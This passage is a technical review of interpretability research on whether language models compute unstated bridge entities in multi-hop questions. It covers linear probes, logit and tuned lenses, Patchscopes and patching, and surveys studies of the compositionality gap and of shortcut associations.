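# Whether Multi-Hop Reasoning in Language Models Leaves Linearly Readable Traces

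## What a multi-hop question asks of a model and what a linear probe measures

A multi-hop question is one whose answer depends on two or more facts taken in sequence. An example, written as a sentence to complete, is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The first hop identifies the animal as the spider, and the second gives its number of legs, eight. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers call an unstated intermediate answer like this the bridge entity.

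A language model may answer such a prompt by first writing that the animal is a spider and then giving the number, which is called chain of thought, or it may output "8" straight away. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), calls the first explicit reasoning and the second implicit reasoning. In implicit reasoning, the bridge entity exists only as numbers inside the network, if the model works it out at all, and researchers disagree about whether it is there. Some hold that models do compute it and that a simple readout can recover it. Others think that models often skip it and use a shortcut, a learned association between web-spinning and eight. Still others think that failing to find the bridge entity with a readout is weak evidence either way.

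More generally, a k-hop question follows a chain

eᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ(eᵢ), for i = 1, …, k

in which e₁ is the entity that the prompt names, each rᵢ is a relation with a single answer, such as "director of" or "birth year of", and eₖ₊₁ is the final answer. Everything from e₂ to eₖ is a bridge entity, so a two-hop question has one and a three-hop question has two. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, build chains of up to six hops in this way from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One of their two-hop examples asks in what year the director of *Jaws* was born. They throw out any chain in which two entities that are not neighbours have a direct link in the database, since a single stored fact could then stand in for several hops.

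### Where an unstated answer could sit

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position the model keeps a long vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

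where hₗ is the hidden state at layer l and Fₗ(hₗ) is what the layer adds. (A layer also draws on the hidden states at earlier positions, which the formula leaves out.) The running sum of these updates is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix U, and gets one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If all goes well, "8" comes out on top for the spider prompt.

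A model that answers immediately has only this one pass through the layers. If it represents "spider" as an intermediate step, that representation must be somewhere in the hidden states. It could be at the word "webs", at the final "is", or spread across several positions. A model with 40 layers produces 440 hidden states on an eleven-token prompt, and researchers have to choose which ones to probe or search them all.

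### What a linear probe does

The commonest tool for the search came from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a small classifier to each layer of a network and measured how well it could predict the right label from that layer alone. Their formula is

probe(h) = softmax(W h + b)

The matrix W has one row for each possible label. Each row gives a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, b adds a constant to each sum, and the probe predicts the label with the highest total. The probe is linear because it computes these totals without multiplying one coordinate by another or applying a threshold.

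To build a probe for bridge entities, a researcher runs many two-hop prompts through the model, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and labels each one with its bridge entity, such as spider or ant. Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label less probability. The model's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio point out that this training problem is convex, so the probe cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The probe should be tested on prompts it did not see in training, ideally ones that share a bridge entity with the training prompts but not their wording. Otherwise it may score well by detecting a word such as "webs" rather than the bridge entity.

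Chance level is the score that guessing would reach. With 20 equally common bridge entities, it is 5%. If half the prompts were about spiders, a probe could score 50% by always answering "spider", so the baseline would have to be 50%. Even a score far above chance can mislead, because the probe is itself trained. When Alain and Bengio probed a digit-recognition network that had not yet been trained, the error fell from 8% to 2% when the probes used features produced by the network's random weights.

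Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter baseline in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained the same kind of probe a second time on a control task, with labels assigned at random, which it can solve only by memorising. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports the finding that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity. This is the main reason to use linear probes despite their weakness. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in reviewing the debate that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input. Such a probe could take "spins webs" from the hidden state and make the first hop itself. A linear probe is much less able to do this, but it can miss information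 that the model doesn't encode linearly.

A bridge entity is linearly readable if a linear map recovers it from a hidden state with accuracy well above a suitable baseline. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a specified model, location in that model, feature definition and dataset. It cites a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on this model reached only 62–75% accuracy when the pieces were labelled black or white, but 99% when they were labelled "mine" or "yours".

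### Lenses and Patchscopes

A probe can only choose among labels supplied in advance. Other readouts need no preset labels because they use the model's own vocabulary or its ability to write. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) covers the four readouts below, alongside probing, as methods for studying intermediate representations.

The logit lens, which a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020, treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one:

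logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

Here norm is the rescaling step that the model applies before its output matrix. The formula amounts to setting every later update to zero. If "spider" ranks near the top of the resulting list at some middle layer, that is a trace of the bridge entity. The readout needs no training, and it is linear apart from the rescaling, which hardly affects the order of the tokens. It works best in late layers. Belrose and colleagues found that in the smaller BLOOM and OPT models, the top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. Earlier layers may represent information in a different format from the one U decodes.

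Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for that difference. They insert a learned translation for each layer:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(U · norm(Aₗ hₗ + bₗ))

The matrix Aₗ and the constant bₗ are trained on ordinary text to match the model's final output distribution as closely as possible. So the tuned lens is linear in the same sense as the logit lens, but it needs training, though not labelled bridge entities. The training target is a drawback for finding bridge entities because it rewards the lens for showing "8" early, but not specifically for showing "spider". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models and the source of the spider prompt, reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer on prompts with an unstated intermediate step.

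The same study introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It asks what a small change to a hidden state does, on average, to what the model will go on to produce. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities, one for each pair of input and output coordinates. For each layer the researchers compute

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

over token positions t, over the same and all later positions t′, and over a thousand prompts that resemble training text. The readout is then

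J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(U · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

The J-lens reduces to the logit lens when Jₗ is the identity matrix. It is linear apart from the same rescaling, and it needs a sample of text to average over but fits no parameters to a target. Averaging over many contexts captures what a hidden state generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in one prompt. The J-lens is limited in detecting bridge entities because its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic version also covers only single-token concepts, so it may cover "spider" but not a film director's full name.

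*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the linear map with the model's own layers. The method takes a hidden state from one run of a model and inserts it into a run on a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", in place of the hidden state at X. The model then continues from that layer and generates a description of the inserted state. The state may first pass through a learned map, but the basic version needs no training data. Because all the remaining layers take part in the reading, the method is expressive but also non-linear. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that those layers can add information that the hidden state did not hold. With the spider prompt, a state that encodes only "animal that spins webs" might come out as "spider" because the second run completed the first hop.

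### Patching, and four claims that need separate evidence

Patching, unlike the readouts described so far, changes the model's original run. The researcher replaces all or part of a hidden state during the run, lets the later layers finish, and looks at how the output changes. For example, one could copy a hidden state from a prompt about ants into the spider prompt at the same layer and position. If the answer changes from 8 to 6, the replaced vector carried something that the output depends on. But the two vectors may differ in much besides the animal, so a narrower replacement is more informative. The J-lens study measures how far the hidden state points along the "spider" direction and along the "ant" direction, swaps those two amounts, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this changed the top answer from 8 to 6.

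With these tools in hand it is possible to be more careful about a loose statement like "the model knew it was a spider". It could mean any of four things:

1. The prompt determines the bridge entity.
2. The bridge entity is linearly readable from some hidden state.
3. The model uses the bridge entity to reach its answer.
4. The model answers correctly.

The first is a fact about spiders and the English language, so it holds whichever model reads the prompt. It is also why success with a very flexible probe proves little. The second is about a hidden state, and establishing it requires a probe or lens, with a baseline. The third is about what the output depends on, and is usually tested by patching. The fourth can be checked with an answer key alone.

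A correct answer to a multi-hop question does not show that the model went through the bridge entity. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often met her name near "United States" could answer correctly without retrieving 1984, so they exclude questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, also found many correct answers with no detectable sign of the intermediate step. A readable bridge entity does not guarantee a correct answer either. According to research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later layers often fail to use a bridge entity that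 the model has correctly retrieved. A model can also carry a readable concept that plays no part in the task, as the J-lens study found with the name of a passage's language when Claude only had to continue the passage.

### How often models answer with nothing written down

Models do answer two-hop questions without written reasoning, but much less reliably than they answer the single hops. Press and colleagues gave this shortfall its name, the compositionality gap, in 2022. They had tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the models consistently failed on combined questions even where they could answer each part. The measure is a share of the questions that a model ought to be able to get right:

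gap = 1 − (questions with every hop and the combined question right) / (questions with every hop right)

A gap of zero would mean that the model always answers the multi-hop question correctly when it knows the component facts. The denominator excludes questions where the model lacks one of those facts, so missing knowledge cannot inflate the gap.

Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement in October 2025 on newer models and a wider range of tasks. Besides factual chains, such as from a book to its author to the author's birth year, they tested antonyms followed by translation, two-step arithmetic, and string manipulation. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model family, failed on 20% to 100% of the examples for which it could solve every individual hop, depending on the task. On four tasks with 100 examples each, this failure rate fell from 72% for the 1-billion-parameter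 Llama 3 to 39% for the 405-billion one, and from 74% to 49% between the 1-billion and 32-billion versions of OLMo 2, another open family. The gains shrank as the models grew, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion Llama did no better than the 70-billion one.

Written reasoning narrowed the gap in both pairs of models. The gap was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. For OpenAI's models, it was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini. Khandelwal and Pavlick are cautious about the OpenAI comparison because o4-mini is proprietary and nobody outside the company can say what else changed.

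Some of the gap may come from the test format. Khandelwal and Pavlick usually did not state the relation in words. The model saw ten examples, such as ten book titles each followed by a year, and had to work out that the year was the author's year of birth. A model could know both facts and still misread the pattern. In October 2026, Detkov and colleagues asked ordinary questions and still found a large gap, which suggests that the format is not the whole explanation. They tested open models with reasoning switched off, and for each model they kept only chains in which it could recall every fact when asked directly. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory. Since the models knew all the facts involved, this is a compositionality gap of 36–63%, no better than the gap Khandelwal and Pavlick found a year earlier, although the questions differ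 too much for a strict comparison. On questions with four or more hops, accuracy was at most 12%.

The same models did far better when the prompt supplied the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so that the models could not rely on memory, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains. All the models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Beyond three hops, Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six, while DeepSeek was no better than chance by five. So the models can chain two or three steps in a single pass, at least when the prompt supplies the facts, but they do poorly when they have to recall the facts themselves.

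Even with the facts in the prompt, success depends on the task. Detkov and colleagues also listed the edges of a random network of 50–60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given start. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named an immediate neighbour 99–100% of the time when asked for one, but a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. This is arguably harder than following a chain, because the model has to rule out points that are also direct neighbours. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler test. The model is given three people's birth years, told that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of these others. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The contrast with the perfect two-hop scores above probably reflects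 the models' scale and training as much as the questions.

There is less evidence on closed models, and Detkov and colleagues tested none. The available results cannot show whether closed models combine facts better than open ones, because they come from different kinds of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to the maximum on the 50 two-hop prompts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, while open models scored 37–64% on the Wikidata chains. The 50 prompts are like the spider example, and researchers wrote them to study how the model reaches its answers. The Wikidata chains came from random walks through a database, so a model could do very well on the prompts and poorly on the chains.

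## The view that the intermediate answer is worked out and can be read

The simplest account of how a model answers a two-hop question in one pass is that it takes the hops in order. Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it works out that the performer is John Lennon, passes that result to the end of the prompt, and retrieves Yoko Ono there. If this is right, a trace of John Lennon should appear around the word "Imagine", and changing that trace should affect the answer. Three studies from the first half of 2024 looked for such evidence in pretrained open models of the time, such as Llama 2 and Pythia, so their figures are best read as describing those models.

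### Testing the hops one at a time

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) built TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 two-hop prompts, from Wikidata. Each prompt is paired with a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity. For example, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" is paired with "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The prompts cover 52 combinations of relations, such as the mother of a song's singer or the birth city of a novel's author. The researchers ran the prompts through Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

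Their main tool is a score for how strongly a hidden state points to the bridge entity. They take the state at the last token of the description ("the singer of 'Superstition'") and compute

recallₗ = log softmax(U · norm(hₗ))ₜ

where t is the first token of the bridge entity's name. This is the log of the probability that the logit lens gives to that token at layer l. A score of zero would mean that the lens was certain of "Stevie", and the score falls as the probability does. Since only the first token counts, a high score for "John" could reflect John Lennon or any other John.

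The score means little by itself because some common names get a high probability almost anywhere, so the first-hop test compares two prompts. The researchers change "Superstition" to "Thriller", or "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of", and check whether Stevie Wonder's score is higher with the original description. By chance, it would be higher 50% of the time. At the best layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the original description gave the higher score 71% of the time when they changed the song and 63% when they changed the relation. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 76%. The rates were much higher for some types of question. On questions about the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the original anthem gave the higher score in 97%, 92% and 100% of cases in the three models, from smallest to largest.

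This is good evidence that the description affects the bridge entity's score, but weaker evidence that anyone could read the bridge entity off the hidden state. The test counts any rise, so a prompt would pass if "Stevie" climbed from 30,000th to 20,000th place in the vocabulary. The 71% also comes from the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter model. A state there can't influence the answer, because the model produces the answer at a later token and no layers remain to carry the information across. At that layer, the score is just the probability that the model would write "Stevie" next, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". The result for changed relations is more useful because it peaked at layer 20 of 32.

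The second-hop test asks whether the model uses the bridge entity. If it does, strengthening Stevie Wonder in the hidden state should bring the model's output on the two-hop prompt closer to its output on the one-hop prompt. Yang and colleagues measure the closeness as

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where p₂ and p₁ are the output distributions for the two-hop and one-hop prompts and H is the cross-entropy between them. They prefer this to accuracy because a model may be wrong about who Stevie Wonder's mother is and still be using Stevie Wonder to get there. They then nudge the hidden state in the direction that raises recall fastest:

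h′ₗ = hₗ + α ∇recallₗ

A prompt passes if consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero. In a network with random weights, half of prompts pass. At the best layer of each Llama 2 model, 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts passed, from the smallest model to the largest. The pass rate for the second hop is therefore only moderately above chance, and the test again measures only the direction of the effect, not its size.

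Yang and colleagues count a prompt as showing the whole pathway when it passes both tests. With the 7-billion-parameter model, up to 46% of prompts with a changed entity and 38% with a changed relation did so, compared with 25% expected by chance. These results may not show that the two hops are linked. For changed entities, the separate tests had peak pass rates of 71% and 64%, so about 45% of prompts would pass both if passing one had no bearing on passing the other. This comparison is rough because the peaks come from slightly different layers.

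Results differed widely between types of question, which the averages don't show. The paper's headline claim is that for certain types the models used the pathway in more than 80% of prompts. However, it counts these types using a lower threshold of 64%, the combined pass rate for two independent tests with 80% pass rates. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) met this threshold with changed entities, and nine did with changed relations. One type, which asks for the national anthem of a country described indirectly, did reach 82% in the 13-billion-parameter model, but it stayed between 66% and 74% in the other two. Yang and colleagues suggest that their figures may be a lower bound, since the tests follow a single route through a single layer and a model may have others.

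Increasing model size improved the first hop but not the second. The researchers offered this as a possible reason why Press and colleagues had found that the compositionality gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models grew. However, the gap did shrink with size in the later Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested.

### Finding where each hop happens

The recall score looks at one position and needs the bridge entity to be visible to the logit lens. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, wanted to know where in the network each hop takes place, and they used Patchscopes to find out. For the John Lennon example the procedure is as follows:

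1. Run the two-hop prompt and save the hidden state at the last token of "Imagine" after a chosen layer.
2. Start a second run on a prompt that lists three entities with short descriptions, beginning "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. At a chosen layer of this run, replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one, let the remaining layers finish, and sample three continuations.
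4. Repeat for every layer of the second run. If any continuation names John Lennon, count the bridge entity as present at the layer that supplied the saved state.

They applied the same procedure to the prompt's last token, "is", to look for Yoko Ono. For each of six models, they compared questions that the model answered correctly with questions that it answered incorrectly even though it could give both facts separately.

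| Model (layers) | Bridge found at description, answer right | Bridge found at description, answer wrong | Mean first layer with bridge, right / wrong | Mean first layer with final answer at last token, answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% | 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 |
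| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears at the description first and the final answer appears at the last token some layers later, as the view predicts. Biran and colleagues also used three methods to look for information passing between the two positions. In one, they stopped the last token from drawing on the description across seven layers at a time and checked whether the model lost the correct answer. With at least one of the three methods, they detected relevant information moving to the last token in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. The bridge entity itself appeared at the last token in 34–75% of these questions, in later layers than at the description.

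This gives only weak support to the claim that the bridge entity is *linearly* readable in the early layers. In Llama 2 13B, Biran and colleagues recovered the bridge entity from two groups of layers. States from early layers yielded it only after further processing in the second run. States from late layers yielded it almost exclusively when inserted after the final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does. So a linear readout through the model's own vocabulary recovers the bridge entity late, while the claim that the first hop finishes early depends on a non-linear readout.

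Biran and colleagues see this as an advantage of Patchscopes, since it can detect an entity that the logit lens misses. But the receiving layers may complete the first hop themselves, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn. A state from layer 5, inserted at layer 2 of a 32-layer model, passes through about thirty more layers, which could resolve it to John Lennon. In that case, the early layers in the table would mark where the information needed for the first hop is assembled, and the hop itself would happen later. A linear probe trained on the same hidden states could help distinguish these two possibilities. Later work on longer chains also describes an exception to the usual order, called "layer-order inversion", in which an answer becomes decodable before the bridge entity that should lead to it.

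### Back-patching, and a first hop that finishes too late

If the hops happen in sequence, the second fact must be available in the layers after the first hop. Each layer of a transformer (the type of network behind these models) has its own weights, so later layers may be unable to retrieve a fact that early layers can. For example, the model might identify John Lennon at layer 12, after the layers that could have retrieved his spouse have already run.

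Biran and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call back-patching. They run the prompt once and save one token's hidden state after a later layer. Then they run the prompt again, insert the saved state at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the model continue as normal. This gives the model a second pass through some of its layers. The method adds no outside information, and the researchers don't need to know what the bridge entity is.

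They tried this on the questions where the model could produce both facts separately but had failed to combine them. In 32–66% of these, depending on the model and the token, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. Llama 2 13B had the lowest rate and Pythia 6.9B the highest. Biran and colleagues conclude that the first hop can finish so late that the remaining layers don't contain the knowledge needed for the second.

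The 66% figure counts a question as repaired if at least one choice of layers works, and a 32-layer model offers 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. The figure is therefore what someone could achieve if they already knew which pair to pick, and Biran and colleagues say that this is not a usable way to answer questions. We would also want to know how often at least one of 496 arbitrary disturbances of similar size would produce the right answer. Still, the pattern of successes suggests more than luck. For instance, at the last token, back-patching in Llama 2 13B worked best when it moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, which is where extra processing for the second hop should help most.

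The evidence that the *first* hop comes late is weaker. In the table, the bridge entity first appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones in four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two. In all four Llama models, back-patching at the last token repaired more failures than back-patching at the description. Biran and colleagues take this as a hint that the main problem may lie at the end of the prompt. The research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* suggests the same. It seems that many failures happen after a successful first hop, and that lateness explains some of them.

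### Several candidates at once

The studies described so far look for one bridge entity per question. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, argue that the model represents a set of possible bridge entities and performs the second hop on all of them together. In their example, the model must give the first letter of the colour of a common banana. In the middle layers of Llama 2 13B, the logit lens shows "yellow" rising along with other colours such as brown and green. In later layers, the colours fade and the corresponding letters replace them.

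To test this more widely they used 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, of 14 types, such as the capital or the calling code of the country where someone was born. The bridge entity is always a country. At each layer they record the logit lens score for each of 117 countries, before the softmax, and call this list A₁. The final scores for the possible answers form a second list, A₂. Their hypothesis is that a fixed table of weights Q turns one into the other:

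A₂ ≈ Q · A₁

Q depends on the second hop ("calling code of") and stays the same whoever the celebrity is. They fitted it by linear regression on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. From about two-thirds of the way through the network, the country scores explained on average more than half of the variation in the final answer scores (R² above 0.5). For calling codes in Llama 2 13B, the average R² was 0.86 at layer 25.

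Two further findings fit the idea of parallel candidates. Shalev and colleagues averaged over all the questions and found that the ten strongest countries ranked in much the same order as their matching answers in the last layer. They argue that this is hard to explain if the model arrives at countries and answers independently, since there would be no reason for the lower-ranked countries and answers to match too. They also wrote questions about 100 invented people, and a map fitted on the real celebrities still predicted the answer scores, though less well, with a mean R² above 0.3. The model has no birthplace to recall for an invented person, but it seems to give some weight to several countries and process each as it normally would.

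Of the three studies, this one addresses the question of linear traces most directly, because both the readout and the map to the answer are linear. It is also the only one without an intervention, and Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show direct causality. The regression raises another concern, because the scores of 117 countries are 117 different linear measurements of the hidden state, and a regression can extract a lot from that many measurements whatever their labels are. Shalev and colleagues report that country scores from the middle layers predicted the final answers better on average than the answers' own scores from the same layers. But for calling codes, this compares 117 predictors with nine, one for each possible first digit. A comparison with the scores of 117 unrelated words would better show whether the country labels matter.

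### The shortcut objection

All of this evidence could also be explained by separate associations learned from training text. "Imagine" often appears near both "John Lennon" and "Yoko Ono", so a model might produce a trace of Lennon and the answer Ono because each is associated with the song. The bridge entity, Lennon, would then be readable but play no part in producing the answer. Even if Lennon appeared in earlier layers than Ono, that would prove little, since one association might surface earlier than the other.

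The celebrity questions are especially open to shortcuts, in which a model links the celebrity directly to the answer. Shalev and colleagues took these questions from Compositional Celebrities, a dataset by Press and colleagues. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, and found the celebrity and the answer together in at least one document for 85% of the dataset's questions. By their counts, the share is 84% for the birthplace questions and 100% for those that ask for a capital. The test with invented people partly addresses this problem, because no document links an invented person to a calling code. But a Japanese-sounding name could activate both Japan and its calling code without the model using the country to find the code.

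Biran and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts by dropping questions that a model could answer with the song missing ("The spouse of the performer is") or with the relation missing ("The spouse of Imagine is"). Yang and colleagues object that this deals with guesses based on the question's wording but overlooks associations between the first entity and the answer. That is slightly harsh, since the prompt without the relation was meant to catch those associations. But "The spouse of Imagine" is an odd phrase, and a model could fail on it and still use the association when answering the full question. Checking what the training text contains is more direct.

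### A dataset built to exclude shortcuts

Yang and colleagues did this in the paper with the Scarlett Johansson example (first released in November 2024 and published in July 2025). To build their dataset, SOCRATES, they generated about 100,000 questions from Wikidata and then removed the suspect ones in several rounds.

They began by looking for facts where many first entities share each bridge entity, so that any particular pairing of first entity and answer would be rare in ordinary text. They also dropped questions where the first entity and the answer had some other connection. The Johansson question fails this test because the country that hosted the Olympics in her birth year is also the country where she was born. Next they removed questions where the name reveals the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does for the United States. To find these, they asked two older models,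 GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from the name alone, and discarded the question if either guessed correctly.

The most drastic round of filtering used text that models train on. Most companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers searched six public collections containing about 4.8 billion distinct documents in total. They removed a question if any version of the first entity's name appeared in the same document as any version of the answer. About 32,000 questions remained, and they kept 7,232 after removing some of the most common type.

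Yang and colleagues ran further checks on each model separately during testing. They excluded a question if the model could also answer it with the first entity blanked out ("In the year the person was born, …"), since it might then be defaulting to a popular answer. They also excluded cases where the model listed several options or wrote down the bridge entity before its answer. Among the remaining questions for which the model got both single facts right, they computed the share it answered correctly. This share, which they call latent composability, equals one minus the compositionality gap on the filtered questions.

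The results depended greatly on the type of bridge entity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5% when it was a country, but only 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. Only 33 questions had a city as the bridge entity and 58 had a university, too few for reliable rates after the further exclusions. Overall, the two models scored 8.4% and 7.6% because 96% of the questions go through a year. The same models would have had high overall scores on a dataset made up mostly of questions that go through a country.

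The 80% figure rests on at most 166 questions, and fewer for any given model, but a stricter filter barely lowered the scores. Yang and colleagues used Google Search to remove every country question whose first entity and answer appeared together on any indexed page. Only five models still had 30 or more usable questions, and their scores fell by an average of 3% in relative terms. This makes a direct association between first entity and answer an unlikely explanation, but an indirect one remains possible. A model asked for the national anthem of the country where Cambodia's Royal University of Law and Economics is based might reach the answer through Phnom Penh or the Khmer language, without ever settling on "Cambodia". It would still be combining facts, but not the two the researchers had in mind.

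Average scores were about three times as high on a comparison set that had almost the same mix of questions but wasn't filtered to prevent shortcuts. So some of the apparent two-hop ability in earlier studies probably came from shortcuts, but the results on the country questions show that not all of it did.

Yang and colleagues found a more direct sign of composition in OLMo 7B, whose developers released its training text and 557 snapshots from its training. Yang's team kept only questions whose first entity and answer never appeared together in any training sequence. In 110 cases the model knew both facts at some point and did not seem to be guessing. It answered the two-hop question in 13 of these, and in 12 of the 13 it started doing so only after learning both facts. A small model can evidently learn to combine facts from ordinary training text, though OLMo rarely did.

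Yang and colleagues speculate that models do better when the intermediate answer is a country than when it is a year because training text more often presents facts about countries in combination, but they stress that nobody has tested this for pretraining. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step internally, with a hint to use the person's birth year, did not help. Letting the models write out their reasoning worked about equally well for countries and years, and raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.6% to 92.8%.

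### Whether a readable bridge goes with a correct answer

If models answer by way of the bridge entity, that entity should be easier to read on the questions they get right. Yang and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, another open model, using only questions for which it could recall both facts. They replaced the Syria example in Biran and colleagues' second prompt with one about a video game, in case naming a country made Patchscopes more likely to output countries. Patchscopes still produced the bridge entity more often for country questions, which models tend to answer correctly, than for year questions, which they tend to get wrong.

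The view predicts this result, but the two kinds of question being compared also differ in other ways. Years may just be harder to read. Patchscopes prompts the model to name and describe an entity, which suits Cambodia better than 1946, and Shalev and colleagues left years out of their analysis because no single token represents a year. A comparison within one kind of question would be fairer. Biran and colleagues' figures are closer to that, since they compare successes and failures under the same procedure, and they show only a weak link between readability and correct answers. In three of the six models, the bridge entity was readable about as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

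A later J-lens experiment swapped "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model than those in the 2024 studies. It gives firmer evidence than any of those studies did that a model can depend on a linearly readable bridge entity. But this view does not yet explain the correct answers for which Khandelwal and Pavlick, also in later work, could not detect a bridge entity.

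## The view that models often answer without an intermediate step

The correct answers that show no sign of a bridge entity are the main evidence for a different account, on which models often go straight from the first entity to the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick write a two-hop task as

y = g(f(x))

where f is the first hop and g is the second. If x is the film *Cape Fear*, then f(x) is its director, Martin Scorsese, and g(f(x)) is 1942, his year of birth. They call the model's processing compositional when f(x) becomes readable on the way to the answer, and direct (or "idiomatic") when the answer appears without any detectable trace of f(x). "Direct" therefore describes what a readout finds. Whether the model really skipped the director is a further question, and it depends on how much the readout can miss.

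### Looking for the intermediate value

Biran and colleagues' prompts spelled out both hops, as in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". Khandelwal and Pavlick did not name the relations in the prompts for their 18 tasks, because doing so might make the model more likely to work hop by hop. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, none of which shared an input, intermediate value or answer with the new question, so the model could not copy these from the examples.

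Most of the analysis concerns Llama 3 3B. Khandelwal and Pavlick kept only examples where this model could answer each hop separately, and for their main results they also required a correct final answer. They then dropped any task with fewer than ten such examples, which left 12 of the 18 tasks. So if no trace of Scorsese turns up, the reason can't be that the model can't name the director of *Cape Fear*.

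For each remaining example, they applied the logit lens at every layer to every token from the start of the new input to the end of the prompt. Their score is

score = max over layers l and positions t of 1 / rank(z, l, t)

where z is the first token of the intermediate value and rank is its place in the lens's ordering of the whole vocabulary. The score is 1 if the intermediate value comes top anywhere, 0.5 if its best place is second, and 0.1 if its best place is tenth. Some tasks can run in either order. For instance, a model could turn "philosophical" into "practical" and then into German "praktisch", or translate it first and find the opposite in German. In those tasks either intermediate counts.

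Taking the best of so many readings makes a high score more likely. "Heartbreak Hotel" and the formatting after it take up seven tokens, so a model with 28 layers has 196 hidden states for them. A low score means the intermediate value ranked poorly in all 196.

### Antonyms and film directors

In one task, the model must find an English word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, going from "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico". In nearly every example, the logit lens shows the English antonym rising in rank in the middle layers and the Spanish word replacing it later, as the compositional account predicts.

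By contrast, when the task goes from a film to its director and then to the director's birth year, Llama 3 3B gives the right year, but the lens does not detect the director's name at any layer before the year appears. This pattern also holds for almost every example. Khandelwal and Pavlick also asked the model to add either 10 or 100 to a number and double the result. Whether an intermediate value was readable depended on which number the model had to add, so the difference isn't simply between words and facts.

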